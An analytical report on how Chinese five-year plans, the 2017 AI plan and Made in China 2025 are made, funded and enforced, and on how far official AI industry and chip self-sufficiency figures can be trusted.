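# How Chinese state planning shapes AI development and AI safety

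## How Chinese state plans are made, funded and enforced

China's Communist Party and government set economic goals in five-year plans. The first began in 1953, and the 15th covers 2026 to 2030. Many more plans cover single industries, technologies, provinces and cities. Artificial intelligence has had its own national plan since July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Later plans deal with AI chips, computing centres and the spread of AI through the economy, and some also include safety goals.

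This kind of planning is looser than the Soviet model that China followed in the 1950s. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes how reformers dismantled rigid central planning after 1978 but kept industrial policy as a tool of guidance. Ministries now announce priorities and use money, land and career incentives for officials to encourage people to pursue them. A number in a Chinese plan may therefore be an order or little more than a forecast, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

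The Party's Central Committee ranks above the state bodies. The National People's Congress, the legislature, meets in full once a year and votes on the five-year plan. Under the State Council, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handles planning, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing and technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet.

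### From the Party's recommendations to a city's plan

Until recently, custom largely determined the order of planning documents. On 12 March 2026 the legislature adopted a law on national development planning and approved the outline of the 15th plan, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The law mostly codifies existing practice. In *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the speech that presented the draft to the legislature, Li (2026) said one purpose of the law was to make the Party's positions the will of the state through legal procedure.

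| Document | Who drafts it | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party recommendations (建议) | The Party leadership | The Central Committee | Not law, but the State Council must draft the outline from them |
| Five-year plan outline (纲要) | The NDRC with other ministries, for the State Council | The National People's Congress | Ranks above every other plan |
| Sectoral plan | One or more ministries | The State Council or the ministry | The authority of the issuing body; must agree with the outline |
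| Ministry action plan | The ministry | Usually the same ministry | An administrative instruction |
| Provincial, city and county outlines | The local government | The local people's congress | Must agree with the plan one level up |

*Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) compares the law's final text with three earlier drafts, which makes it possible to trace closely how the plan outline is approved. The NDRC's draft goes first to the Party Central Committee and the State Council. Then the legislature's finance committee examines a preliminary version, delegations discuss the draft at the annual session, and the full assembly votes on a text the Party leadership has already considered. Later changes also need the Party's consent and then a vote by the legislature's standing committee.

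Writers often conflate the recommendations with the outline. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026), for instance, dates the 15th plan to October 2025, when the Party issued its recommendations. The outline, with its table of indicators, came five months later.

The outline has legal standing, but it does not bind everyone in the same way. Under Article 4 of the law, its functions are to state the government's strategic intentions, set the government's work priorities and "guide and regulate" the conduct of social actors. Earlier drafts referred to "business entities" instead of social actors. Neither wording obliges a private company to meet a target, and the article on punishment covers only state employees.

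Most of the detail is in sectoral plans. In 2010 the State Council named seven "strategic emerging industries" and set targets for their contribution to GDP. The NDRC and MIIT then wrote five-year plans for individual fields such as biotechnology and new materials. The 2017 AI plan is also a sectoral plan, as is the AI Plus Initiative, the State Council's August 2025 policy for spreading AI through the economy. The legislature voted on neither. DiPippo and colleagues cite a count by Fang, Li and Lu, who used a language model to sort about three million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and found that some 770,000 concerned industrial policy. In the new outline the government promises fewer and better plans, and the NDRC must check any plan that goes to the Party centre or the State Council for approval.

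Provinces send their draft outlines to the NDRC before their own people's congresses vote, and file the approved versions with it afterwards. The law also calls on local governments to adapt plans to local conditions. Some places have their own planning rules. Shanghai's legislature passed a 40-article regulation in 2025, according to Shine's *City passes new urban planning law for long-term development*.

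Analysts disagree about how much room this leaves for local initiative. In the earlier reform decades, local governments often chose what to try and Beijing approved the results afterwards. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026), an analysis of the new law, describes a reversal in which the centre fixes the scope, tools and risk limits of a local trial in advance. DiPippo and colleagues are less sure that the centre has achieved this control, because they find that local incentives and protectionist habits persist despite the new compliance tools.

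### Binding and anticipatory targets

EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, lists 20 headline indicators and marks each as binding or anticipatory. Officials must meet the eight binding targets, one of which is to raise the non-fossil share of energy consumption from 21.7 percent in 2025 to 25 percent by 2030. The other twelve are anticipatory, which means that the government expects markets and policy to bring them about. For example, it expects the output of core digital industries to rise from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030.

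None of the 20 indicators is about AI, but the outline's closing chapter gives a rule for sorting goals that aren't labelled binding or anticipatory. Officials must divide up and assign responsibility for the binding indicators and the tasks in public services, environmental protection and security. For industrial development, their job is to create favourable conditions. Goals for the growth and use of AI count as industrial development, so they are best read as anticipatory, even where a sectoral plan gives them a percentage and a year.

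AI safety has no binding indicator either. The two indicators under the table's "Security and Safeguards" heading measure the capacity to produce grain and energy.

An anticipatory target can still influence local officials, even though the centre does not require them to meet it. A provincial leader who hopes for promotion may treat the target as a demand and write a higher number into the provincial plan.

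### How a line in a plan reaches an official or a firm

One line in the 15th outline, for example, calls for high-end computer-controlled machine tools. Under the planning law, the NDRC and other ministries write an opinion on how to carry out the whole outline. Every region and department then lists its own tasks, which the outline requires to be "practical, assessable, and detailed". The State Council also divides the main indicators into yearly targets in an annual plan. By this stage, a province with a machinery industry would have a machine-tool task with a deadline, and a bureau would have to report on it.

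Plans are also enforced through the evaluation of cadres (Party and state officials). Under Article 34, a region's or department's record in carrying out the plan is an "important reference" for judging its performance. This wording is fairly weak because it makes the plan one consideration among others and applies to the region or department, while individual officials' careers depend on the Party's personnel system.

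Officials' personal stake in state plans is promotion. The Peking University economist Zhou Li'an has long described Chinese local government as a "political tournament", in which officials compete for promotion on a few simple numbers. China Policy notes that this encourages work on whatever is measured and neglect of the rest. In Zhou's account, officials now compete on many goals at once, and an environmental or safety failure blocks promotion. Under this pressure, some officials do well on every goal, while others "lie flat" and do as little as possible. Schindowski and colleagues add that local leaders have to protect jobs and social peace as well as follow central priorities.

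In 2026 the Party began a campaign on the "correct view of political achievement", aimed first at leaders at county level and above. It targets showy projects that help officials' careers but leave localities with hidden debt. Auditors and anti-corruption bodies are also responsible for supervising how officials carry out the plan. China Policy judges that the rules on unauthorised changes to plans are still too vague to be effective.

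The budget is the most direct of several funding routes. Article 27 gives the plan's major tasks and projects priority for central funds. Officials acknowledge that this link has been loose. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, told the legislature's standing committee in April 2025 that plan goals and policy tools were sometimes out of step, in a statement published in the official gazette. China Policy finds that the connection between planning and budgeting is still underdeveloped under the new law.

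A second route is the government guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund meant to draw private money into sectors that plans favour. The fund buys shares in companies rather than giving them cash, as a subsidy would. Commitments to such funds have grown greatly since 2014. DiPippo and colleagues at RAND found corruption, short-term thinking and rules that tie a fund's investments to its home area. The last two are a problem for AI, because it takes a long time to pay off and the best firms may be in another province. The researchers doubt that tighter supervision alone will fix these weaknesses, because they come from how the funds are set up.

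Bank credit reaches more firms, because loans remain the main source of corporate finance in China. The state owns much of the banking system, so regulators can steer lending toward priority sectors without new budget spending. They did so on a large scale during the COVID-19 years. Before then, industry had accounted for only a small share of loan growth.

Governments can also create demand for companies' products. Procurement rules may favour domestic products, and the outline calls for better policies on "first-unit" applications, which help makers of new equipment find buyers for untested machines. For the machine-tool maker in the example, a first buyer could be worth more than a grant.

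Official designations give firms access to several of these benefits at once. Ministries run programmes such as "Little Giants", for specialised smaller firms, and "Single Champions", for leaders in one product. Schindowski and colleagues call this a "tournament-like system", in which firms compete for a place and the winners gain preferential access to capital, land, energy or data from several sources. They cite interviews by Branstetter and colleagues, which found that the rules are so complicated that companies often hire specialists to navigate the subsidy programmes. Cities and districts compete in a similar way to host pilots and demonstration zones. However, a successful pilot is weak evidence for a national policy, because pilot programmes often lose effectiveness when the government extends them, according to Wang and Yang (2025) and other work cited by DiPippo and colleagues.

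State-owned companies get more direct instructions, since the state appoints their managers. But the RAND study finds that Beijing prefers to leave fast-moving fields, including AI, electric vehicles, biotechnology and drones, to private firms. In these fields the state relies on regulation, Party organisations inside companies, small state shareholdings known as "golden shares" and the designations just described. The plan therefore affects a private AI company mainly through opportunities and pressures, which give the company reason to describe its work in the plan's terms whether or not the plan changed that work.

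### From subsidies to mandates and investment

Tighter local budgets have left less room for discretionary spending, and DiPippo and colleagues found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have all levelled off or fallen since peaking around 2022. In their account, the state increasingly acts as an investor and coordinator, using guidance funds, targeted credit, stock-market reforms and mandates, such as rules on what public bodies must buy. This shifts part of the cost of industrial policy from the public budget to banks, companies and other institutions.

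The evidence for the decline in subsidies and tax breaks comes largely from the accounts of listed non-financial companies. It leaves out unlisted start-ups, which is an important gap for AI. Not all the newer tools have grown to offset the decline. The surge in industrial lending is probably ending, and companies raised less money on China's specialised technology markets than in 2020–2023. Despite the decline in tax breaks, tax incentives for research and development have become more important to companies' research spending.

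The RAND researchers leave open whether mandates are more efficient than subsidies or simply shift costs to the organizations that must comply, but they think the move towards mandates makes costs harder to measure. A subsidy appears in somebody's accounts. If a rule makes a public hospital buy a weaker domestic computer, the loss shows up as slower work, if at all. Outside estimates based on government spending will therefore tend to understate the effort behind an AI goal, and by more now than in 2020.

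### What anquan and controllable mean

Two words in the plans can mislead people reading about AI safety in translation. The first is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety from accidents and security against attack or political threat. The 15th outline, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, uses both senses in Part 14, which is about 国家安全 ("national security") and includes Chapter 53 on 公共安全 ("public safety"). A Chinese goal for "AI *anquan*" might concern a model that harms its users, one that hackers can steal, or one that produces politically forbidden text, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding sentences.

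The other word is *kekong* (可控), "controllable". The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for development that is 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". That passage is about reducing the risks of AI, and the word there means that AI stays under human or state control. But in the set phrase 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable", it means that China can make and maintain a technology without foreign suppliers. DiPippo and colleagues, who translate the phrase as "independent and controllable", explain that Chinese leaders see such technologies as buffers against external pressure.

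A Chinese-made chip running a model that its operators cannot stop would be "controllable" in the industrial sense but not in the safety sense. The number of times the word appears in plans is therefore weak evidence of how seriously planners take loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human oversight and nobody can readily stop or correct it.

### Three questions to ask of a target

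Some goals are defined so loosely that they are hard to miss. For GDP growth in 2026–2030, the outline gives only "a reasonable range", with a number to follow each year. Where there is a firm number, the government largely evaluates its own performance. The NDRC leads the drafting of the outline and, under Article 32, the evaluation of the results. Its mid-term report goes to the legislature's standing committee and then to the public, although the final version of the law added that publication should take "an appropriate" form. The 15th outline opens by stating that China accomplished the main objectives of the 14th plan "with success". Checking whether China met a target as originally written requires going back to the threshold, date and unit in the earlier text.

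A figure can change because someone changed what it counts. The outline's review of the past five years puts the share of surface water of good quality (Grade III or better) at over 90 percent, but the table of indicators in EUCLERA's translation gives 80 percent for 2025 and a target of 85 percent for 2030. Read literally, the 2030 target is below the level reported in the review. A change in which waters are monitored or a translation error might explain the gap, but the table has no note about it. This discrepancy affects a binding target in a field with physical measurements. Measures such as the size of the "core AI industry" or the rate of AI adoption depend far more on definitions, and officials who gain from a high figure often supply the data.

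Whether the plan caused the result is the hardest of the three questions to answer. Planners can choose a target close to where the trend was already heading. For example, the binding goal for fine-particle air pollution in cities is a fall from 28 micrograms per cubic metre to below 27 in five years. Similarly, if ministries pick the strongest firms as Little Giants, those firms will probably outgrow their rivals even if the title does nothing for them. Schindowski and colleagues state that they do not evaluate the causal effects of the programmes they describe. DiPippo and colleagues point out that China became the world's largest exporter without a unified national industrial strategy, which gives some reason to doubt that plans cause the results that follow them. To credit a plan with a result, one needs some idea of what similar firms or cities did without its help.

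## The 2017 AI plan and its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council released the AI plan on 20 July 2017, when other developed countries were treating AI as a strategic technology. Chinese leaders hoped to build a "first-mover advantage" before the field settled. The economy had slowed to what they called a "new normal" and needed another source of growth. They also expected AI to help with an ageing population, pollution and "social governance", which in the plan includes tracking shifts in public mood to keep society stable. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a project that translates Chinese technology policy, shows that the drafters openly acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

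The 2017 AI plan's translators disagreed about what kind of document it was. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre argues that the plan lacks the single clear objective of the Moon landing. He compares it to a letter to Santa, with many wishes and little on how to fulfil them apart from money, and thinks some phrases are there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster note that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, stood to gain from a plan that linked AI to nearly all its other programmes. Elsa Kania takes the competition with the United States more seriously, and sees the plan as a detailed agenda backed by sustained funding.

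### What the plan set for each date

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
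| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan also has legal and ethical milestones and a promise of "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. The core industry would have to grow by 20 to 22 percent a year to get from each goal to the next, which is fast but not unusual for a young technology sector. *AI Policy and China*, a later DigiChina collection, suggests that the drafters themselves might call their dozen-year targets "educated guesses".

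It is nearly impossible to tell whether the goals for related industries have been met. China Daily (2024) cited a report that put the "market size" of generative AI in China at around 14.4 trillion yuan in 2023, which would already exceed the 2030 goal. But that is more than the 14.09 trillion yuan of value added that all of China's core digital industries produced in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025). Market size and value added are different measures, but generative AI alone could not have been that large in 2023 under any sensible definition. The figure presumably includes whole industries that AI affects.

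### The industry ministry's product targets

In December 2017 the industry ministry, MIIT, followed with a three-year action plan for 2018–2020. It has what the State Council's text lacks, namely performance figures for particular products. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives these among others:

- Speech recognition in Chinese should reach an average accuracy of 96 percent across different settings, and over 92 percent from five metres away.
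- Face recognition in complex, moving scenes should detect more than 97 percent of faces and identify more than 90 percent correctly.
- The best medical imaging systems should detect over 95 percent of common diseases of organs such as the brain, lung and eye, with fewer than 1 percent false negatives and 5 percent false positives.
- Chips for training AI in data centres should perform 128 trillion operations a second (128 TFLOPS) at 16-bit precision, and more than 1 TFLOPS per watt.

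The speech target has the clearest result. A year before the deadline, China Electronics News (2019) reported accuracy above 97 percent for the main platforms, including those of Baidu, iFlytek and Sogou. The article appeared in a special issue for the ministry's annual work conference and names no test. Speech is much easier to recognize in clean recordings than in a noisy room, so 97 percent on a company's own test doesn't establish that a platform met the target of a 96 percent average across settings. Still, China was already strong in this field in 2017, when the State Council described the country as leading the world in voice and visual recognition.

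Most of the targets are hard to assess because the ministry did not specify a test. It named no test set for the face-recognition figure. It wanted accuracy above 85 percent for translation between Chinese and English, but a sentence can have several good translations, so the score depends on who grades it. In the medical target, a system that misses fewer than 1 percent of cases already catches more than 99 percent of them, so the 95 percent figure is redundant unless it measures something else.

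The chip target is the best specified because it gives a unit and a numerical precision. But China Electronics News offered only general praise for chips, such as the claim that a Tsinghua University design was about a thousand times more efficient than existing graphics processors. That claim is about a research chip's efficiency, so it doesn't show whether a Chinese company was selling a 128-TFLOPS part by 2020.

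### The size of the core AI industry

By the official count, China met the first two industry goals years early. Xinhua (2021) reported a 2020 figure of 303.1 billion yuan, twice the goal, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. The reported growth of 15.1 percent implies about 263 billion yuan in 2019, so on this count the industry had passed the 2020 goal before the year began. It had passed the 2025 goal by June 2022, when an MIIT statement carried by China Banking News put the core industry above 400 billion yuan.

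Private estimates from the same years are far lower. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected a Chinese AI market of $6.27 billion in 2020, according to Xinhua's *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth* (2020). This is a little over 40 billion yuan, less than a third of the goal. *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020), from the Chinese consultancy iiMedia Research, puts the core industry at just over 51 billion yuan in 2019. *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022), from another consultancy, iResearch, gives a higher figure of nearly 200 billion yuan for 2021. So China either doubled its 2020 target or missed it by more than two-thirds, depending on whose definition of the industry is used.

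MIIT's own statements don't always agree with CAICT's numbers either. In February 2023 an official put the core industry above 500 billion yuan, Xinhua reported, and Global Times cited the ministry as saying the industry grew 700 percent between 2019 and 2022. That eightfold rise would put the 2019 figure at roughly 63 billion yuan, close to iiMedia's estimate and less than a quarter of CAICT's. The 2019 figure may use a narrower definition of the industry than the 2022 figure.

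In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said the core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). If so, China passed its 2030 goal five years early. CAICT had earlier forecast this figure at a forum, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). Less than two weeks after that report, the ministry gave the figure only as "exceeding 1 trillion yuan" at its annual conference, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025).

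#### A check using Beijing's share

Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called this half of the national total. That implies a national industry of about 700 billion yuan, which would have had to grow by about 71 percent to reach 1.2 trillion in one year.

Two national bodies support the starting figure. The China Internet Network Information Center put the industry above 700 billion yuan in 2024, according to People’s Posts and Telecommunications News' *China’s AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025), and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) gave the same number in Global Times' *What does China’s $96b AI industry mean for the world?* (2025). Both described growth of over 20 percent a year for several years. A jump from that rate to 71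 percent would be extraordinary, and CAICT put growth at 40 percent in Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026).

The two rates differ because CAICT starts from a higher figure for 2024. TechNode (2025) broke that figure down into 309.9 billion yuan for infrastructure, 31.5 billion for models and frameworks, and 566.5 billion for applications, about 908 billion in total. For 2025, CAICT reported growth of 59, 189 and 22 percent in these segments. Those rates give about 493, 91 and 691 billion yuan, or 1,275 billion in total, 40 percent more than in 2024. CAICT's figures for the two years are therefore consistent, and nothing suggests that it changed the definition between them.

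The break in the figures comes earlier, in the total for 2023. CAICT put growth in 2024 at 24 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025). That implies a 2023 total of about 730 billion yuan, but in June 2024 China Daily had reported 578.4 billion. A wider definition or better data could explain the increase of about 150 billion yuan.

| Year | Earlier and other official counts (billion yuan) | CAICT's newer count (billion yuan) | Private estimates (billion yuan) |
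|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 263 (implied) | | 51 (iiMedia Research) |
| 2020 | 303 | | just over 40 (IDC and Inspur) |
| 2021 | | | nearly 200 (iResearch) |
| 2022 | about 508 (implied) | | |
| 2023 | 578 | about 730 (implied) | |
| 2024 | over 700 | 908 | |
| 2025 | | about 1,275 (calculated) | |

If the lower count had also grown by 40 percent in 2025, it would have reached about 980 billion yuan, close to the 2030 goal instead of well past it. The growth is probably real, but around 200 billion yuan of the apparent rise from 700 billion to 1.2 trillion comes from switching between counts.

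#### What counts as core

The application segment makes up more than half of CAICT's total, and TechNode attributes the segment's growth in 2024 to AI smartphones, computers and connected vehicles. The government's standards guide, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), defines the application layer as the use of AI technology in other industries. That sounds a lot like the "related industries" of the 2017 plan, but the State Council gave no rule for deciding which category a smart car belongs in when it set its targets. Without the application segment, the 2025 total falls to about 584 billion yuan. That is far below a trillion but comfortably above the 400 billion goal for 2025, so it is fairly safe to say that goal was met.

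Manufacturers have a strong incentive to label their phones as AI products. Huanqiu (2026) reported that CCID, the institute behind one of the 700 billion figures, has complained that companies overuse the term "AI terminal" for phones, computers and glasses, and that advertised functions often don't match what users get. If the total includes whatever is labelled as AI, it can grow when companies relabel products that people would have bought anyway.

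CAICT's segment figures, which TechNode describes as revenue, may also involve double counting. When a chip maker sells to a cloud company, which sells computing time to an app developer, the same yuan can be counted three times. The statistics bureau avoids this in its digital economy accounts by using value added, which subtracts what a firm buys from others, but AI is not one of the four main groups in those accounts.

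City figures show how loosely the boundaries of the AI industry are drawn. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's industry above 550 billion yuan after growth of more than 30 percent, which implies roughly 420 billion in 2024. Together with Beijing's 350 billion, that makes some 770 billion yuan, more than the national total implied by Beijing's own claim. That total would leave no room for any other province, including Guangdong and Zhejiang, where Tencent and Alibaba are based. Beijing's estimate for 2024 also rose quickly. In December 2024 the city expected just over 300 billion yuan for the year and announced that it would meet a three-year goal a year early, according to *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024). Six months later the estimate was nearly 350 billion.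 The city is aiming for over 550 billion in 2026, according to *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026).

CAICT has led the drafting of two standards, one defining the AI sector and one defining an AI company, so that statisticians and policymakers can use the same rules. The standards come nine years after the State Council first set AI targets in yuan. It is unclear whether anyone will recalculate the figures for earlier years using the new definitions. Unless someone does, the new figures won't be comparable with the targets' starting point.

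### Breakthroughs and the gap with American models

The technological goal for 2025 has two parts, and China did better on the one calling for "some technologies and applications" to reach a world-leading level. It had met that target by the end of 2025, though the target was easy for a country with so many engineers. Li Lecheng said that China ranked first in downloads of open-source AI models over the previous year. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) describes GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the most widely used reinforcement learning method for large models. GRPO has a model produce several answers to one question and rewards those that score above the group's average, which avoids training a second model as a judge. Chinese companies also run models on a very large scale. CAICT cites company statements that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, processed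 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in October 2025, compared with 42 trillion at Google.

"Major breakthroughs in basic theories" is a harder claim to support. GRPO and the sparse attention methods of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which let a model skip most of a long text when it works out the next word, are important engineering advances, but they mainly make an existing kind of model cheaper to train and run. CAICT acknowledges that Moonshot, Alibaba and Ant Group all built models with around a trillion parameters in 2025, and that none brought a leap like that of OpenAI's o1, the American model that made it standard for models to reason at length before answering.

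Most measurements of the AI gap between China and the United States compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the lag between them is a reasonable estimate of the national gap.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of capabilities. The gap may be somewhat wider in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 could nonetheless turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, according to an October 2026 report listed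 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so scores on them partly reflect preparation. This is a reason to treat four months as the optimistic end of the range. None of these comparisons covers models that companies in either country keep to themselves.

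The gap at the end of 2025 is more relevant to the 2025 goal than today's gap. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of that year. The 17-benchmark analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. At the deadline, Chinese developers were therefore close followers in general-purpose models and leaders in open release. To meet the 2030 goal of being the world's primary centre of AI innovation, they would have to catch up, and in 2026 they still lagged by four months or more.

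### Whether the plan made the difference

The plan predates large language models. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design these models are based on, in June 2017, a month before the plan came out, and few people anywhere foresaw what it would lead to. The State Council's research priorities were "big data intelligence", systems that combine text, images and sound, swarm intelligence, human-machine hybrids and autonomous systems. The plan's closest reference to such models was a line on cognitive computing models with natural language understanding at their core.

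Three years later, the officials running the plan's main research programme still had other priorities. The *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, a draft call for proposals, lists neural networks modelled on the brain as its first topic and requires at least a million artificial neurons. Spiking networks, which pass signals in short pulses as nerve cells do, come next. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. It is difficult to credit the plan with choosing the technology behind most of the recent progress, although the order of topics doesn't show how the money was divided, and governments elsewhere also backed approaches that later mattered less.

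In 2017, Triolo and Webster argued that China was bound to be among the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030 because its private companies held the data and could pay for the best people, and that a government plan might not be the reason. The size and timing of China's growth are also about what one would expect of a large technology economy in a worldwide boom. By official counts, the industry grew by 13.9 percent in 2023, six years after the plan, and by 40 percent in 2025, when AI was booming everywhere. China's infrastructure segment grew by 59 percent in 2025, close to the 56 percent rise in capital spending that Morgan Stanley, quoted by CAICT, forecast for eleven of the world's largest cloud companies.

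Direct state spending on research was also smaller than many people assumed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated from sparse public data that China's government spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018. It was more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions. Spending was probably not far above the US government's and leaned towards applied work. Guidance funds may have invested as much as a few billion dollars a year in private companies, but CSET warned that this figure could be inflated.

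The case for the plan rests more on coordination than on research money. Creemers had doubts about the text but cautioned against dismissing it as paperwork, because officials put political capital into such a document and then commit considerable resources to it. Kania noted plans for new AI majors and institutes at universities and for larger graduate programmes. Training takes years, so a push that began in 2017 would have started to supply researchers about when companies needed them for language models. The State Council also made open source one of the plan's four basic principles, and Chinese companies now lead in open models. The plan may have contributed to that lead, although companies trying to win users from better-known American rivals also have a commercial reason to give their models away.

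Local governments, ministries and designated companies all had reasons to act on the plan, and their actions probably made some investment happen earlier. They are less likely to have changed the direction of research. Nobody has a comparison that would settle the question, such as a field of similar promise that planners ignored. The plan's drafters were right on a major point, that AI would be worth preparing for. Their yuan targets are weak evidence either way, because growth of about 20 percent a year was a modest assumption and the people counting could widen the definition of AI over time.

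## Made in China 2025 and the target for home-made chips

The 2017 AI plan listed high-end chips among China's main weaknesses. An earlier plan, Made in China 2025, was already supposed to reduce this weakness and many others. The State Council issued it in May 2015, and it covered ten industries, including railways, aircraft, medicines and new energy vehicles (mostly electric cars). Chips, also called semiconductors or integrated circuits, came under information technology. CSET's *Notice of the State Council on the Publication of Made in China 2025* (2022) gives the plan's two aims as making Chinese manufacturers more competitive and reducing dependence on foreign goods. Later stages run to 2049, when China aims to lead global manufacturing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

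The United States put tariffs on goods linked to the plan in 2018, and Chinese officials stopped using its name. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) explains that they kept the policies. The study, from the research firm Rhodium Group, is one of three evaluations published as the plan reached its deadline.

### What the plan set for chips

The chip figures are in a separate technical roadmap, which an advisory committee led by a vice premier wrote in September 2015. CSET's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020) translates the part on information technology. The committee expected local output to meet 41 percent of Chinese demand for chips in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. It gave no overall figure for 2025, but the midpoint between its 2020 and 2030 figures is 62 percent.

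There were also narrower goals. Factories were to mass-produce chips with 16- and 14-nanometre processes by 2020 (a smaller number means a more advanced process that fits more circuitry into the same space). By 2025, Chinese-made chips were to have 40 percent of the home market for mobile devices, and more than 30 percent of brand-name servers sold in China were to run on Chinese-made processors. The chapter on integrated circuits lists server processors and memory among its priorities, but no graphics processors or other chips designed for AI.

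The Chinese government calls the roadmap non-binding. The staff study *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treats it as semi-official because senior officials endorsed it.

### Where the 70 percent target came from

The plan's 70 percent self-sufficiency goal is for basic components and materials, though many accounts give it as a target for chips by 2025. USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, a summary from a US technology industry group, gives the goal as 40 percent self-sufficiency by 2020, and later 70 percent, in critical basic components, such as those for aerospace, communications, railway equipment and home appliances. Blaugher and colleagues quote the category as "core basic components and key basic materials" and describe the 70 percent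 as a requirement for the whole economy. Boullenois and colleagues state that the plan has no explicit self-sufficiency target for semiconductors.

Later writers applied the figure to chips alone. An article on the trade site Design & Reuse presents 40 and 70 percent as the plan's goals for integrated circuits. The market research firm IC Insights measured China against the 70 percent figure in *China Forecast to Fall Far Short* (2021). Emily Weinstein, then at CSET, repeated it in a collection of expert comments by Inkster, Weinstein and Lee. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, used it in a submission to the US government ten years after the plan came out. This holds China to a chip target that the State Council did not set, though the mistake is easy to make because a chip is a component.

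### How the self-sufficiency rate depends on the definition

Boullenois and colleagues found three meanings of self-sufficiency in the roadmap:

- the market share of goods made in China
- the share of goods that Chinese firms design and produce themselves
- the proportion of parts and materials that are both local and under Chinese control.

One executive told them that companies had quietly heard that anything produced in China could count. The researchers think the vagueness might be intentional.

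IC Insights' figures for 2020 show how much the rate depends on whether foreign-owned plants count. Chinese customers bought $143.4 billion worth of chips that year, and plants in China made $22.7 billion worth, equal to 15.8 percent of those purchases. But foreign companies such as South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, Taiwan's TSMC and America's Intel owned many of those plants. Companies with headquarters in China made only $8.3 billion worth, equal to 5.8 percent of purchases.

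Counting chips by who designed them would give a different rate. Neither of these figures includes a chip that a Chinese company designs but pays a factory in Taiwan to make. The closest available number is $39.8 billion of chip sales in 2020, which Weinstein cites from the Semiconductor Industry Association. It would put the rate at about 28 percent, but the true rate was probably lower because the sales figure seems to include exports and some devices that IC Insights leaves out.

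| What counts as Chinese | Value in 2020 | Share of the $143.4 billion market |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China by any company | $22.7 billion | 15.8% |
| Chips made in China by Chinese companies | $8.3 billion | 5.8% |
| Chips sold by Chinese companies, wherever made | $39.8 billion (not fully comparable) | at most about 28% |

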